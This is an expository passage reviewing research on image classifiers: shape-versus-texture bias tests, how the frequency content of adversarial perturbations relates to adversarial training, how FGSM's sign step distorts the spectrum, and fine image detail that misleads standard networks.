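Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in the conflicting images. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have prompted them to think about shape.

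Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time instead. They shuffled the cells of a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt large-scale shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt small-scale shape, smoothed surfaces while preserving edges to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNetV2 are recent convolutional networks. ViT and CLIP ViT are vision transformers, and CLIP ViT was trained to match images with text.

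| Classifier | Large-scale shape disrupted | Small-scale shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6 | 42.3 | 89.7 | 95.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
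| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

On this evidence, the older networks depended most on small-scale shape, such as the outline of an eye or a wheel. Modern training methods more than doubled the ResNet-50's score without changing its design, and ViT scored almost the same as ConvNeXtV2. Networks for satellite and aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those for medical images depended more on colour.

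Comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing preserved about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle preserved about 18% of the shape. Part of the large drop in the second column may therefore come from the stronger alteration. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

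Zhang and Zhu compare networks on the same altered images, so their results still hold under this revision. Some of what they call texture may be small-scale shape, which a 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 shuffle leaves largely intact.

### Fine and coarse patterns

An image is also a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form fine detail. The Fourier transform measures the strength of each wave in an image, a perturbation or a gradient.

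*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial perturbations for an ordinary network were spread evenly over all frequencies, although many researchers had assumed that they were mainly high-frequency. Low frequencies dominate photographs, so the perturbations have a larger share of fine detail than photographs do. An attacker can still use the other frequencies if the high ones are removed. Adversarial training shifted the perturbations towards low frequencies.

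The effect of adversarial training on frequency sensitivity depends on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet networks already favoured low to middle frequencies after ordinary training, and that adversarial training only made them concentrate further on those frequencies. But on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reversed which frequencies were most vulnerable. The paper found similar behaviour under L2 attacks.

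*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) swapped the high and low frequencies of every CIFAR-10 image and trained a network adversarially on the swapped images with L2 attacks. The perturbations stayed in the high frequencies throughout training, with almost nothing in the low ones. The frequencies that adversarial training favours therefore depend on where the images carry their information, and it has no fixed preference for smooth patterns. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also links the frequencies in a perturbation to those the network itself favours.

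Filtering the image tests more directly which features a network relies on. When Zhang and Zhu removed the high frequencies from Caltech-256 photographs, the ordinary network kept 15.8% of its correct answers and the L∞-trained network kept 71.1%. When they removed the low frequencies instead, the ordinary network kept 16.5% and the L∞-trained network 3.6%.

Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, reached a similar result by rebuilding images from a limited number of patterns, each the product of one row and one column of numbers. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified the images much better with 100 patterns than with 50, although the added patterns contribute almost nothing meaningful to a person. Robust networks did much better than the ordinary one when there were few patterns, and those trained against L∞ and L2 attacks differed only slightly.

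### What the sign does to the spectrum

FGSM adds fine detail of its own, because taking the sign of the gradient changes its frequencies. Suppose eight neighbouring pixels have these slopes:

(8, 8, 8, 8, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)

The first four form a smooth patch, and the last four flicker. The flicker makes up about 0.02% of the gradient's squared length. After the sign function, the slopes become

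(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

and the flicker makes up 50%. Anyone who analysed the FGSM perturbation would conclude that the network responds strongly to fine detail, when its response to that detail is almost zero.

Taking the sign also adds frequencies that the gradient lacks. If the slopes follow a sine wave, their signs form a square wave, and about 19% of its squared length lies in waves at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the original frequency.

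In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) treat the change of direction caused by taking the gradient's sign as a defect of the attack. If the gradient's components follow a normal distribution, the cosine between the gradient and its sign is about 0.80, so about 36% of the perturbation's squared length lies outside the gradient's direction. Replacing the sign step improved untargeted attacks by an average of 9.5% on networks whose weights the attacker could not see.

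A one-step L2 perturbation is the gradient multiplied by a number, so it has the same frequencies as the gradient, apart from the effects of clipping. Any difference in frequency between one-step L∞ and L2 perturbations for the same network and image therefore comes from the attack, not the network. PGD under an L∞ limit has the same problem because it takes the sign of the gradient at every step. Studies of which frequencies a classifier is sensitive to should therefore analyse the raw gradient as well as the perturbation.

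### When fine detail misleads

Ilyas and colleagues treated non-robust features as helpful on ordinary images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Jammers* that these features may also cause errors on such images. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained against L2 attacks of size 1, on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard model was more accurate overall, but it misclassified 2,140 photographs (4.3%) that the robust model classified correctly. The share was similar (4.5%) for robust models trained against L∞ attacks of size 1/255.

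After the high frequencies were removed from those 2,140 photographs, the standard model classified 31.8% of them correctly. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both models had classified correctly. Some of the recovery would occur even if high frequencies had not caused the errors, because the photographs were chosen for the model's mistakes, so its accuracy on them started at zero and could only rise. A fair control would be other photographs that the standard model misclassified by an equally small margin.

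Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the high frequencies of a misclassified photograph onto the low frequencies of a correctly classified one. The standard model gave the hybrid the first photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, little more than the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. They conclude that fine detail misleads the model only when combined with the layout of its own image. But the low frequencies alone are enough to classify most of the receiving photographs, so they might outweigh any transplanted detail, misleading or not.

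Location clearly has some effect. Cropping the edges by 2% removed about a third of the 2,140 photographs from the group but added about as many others, so its size hardly changed.
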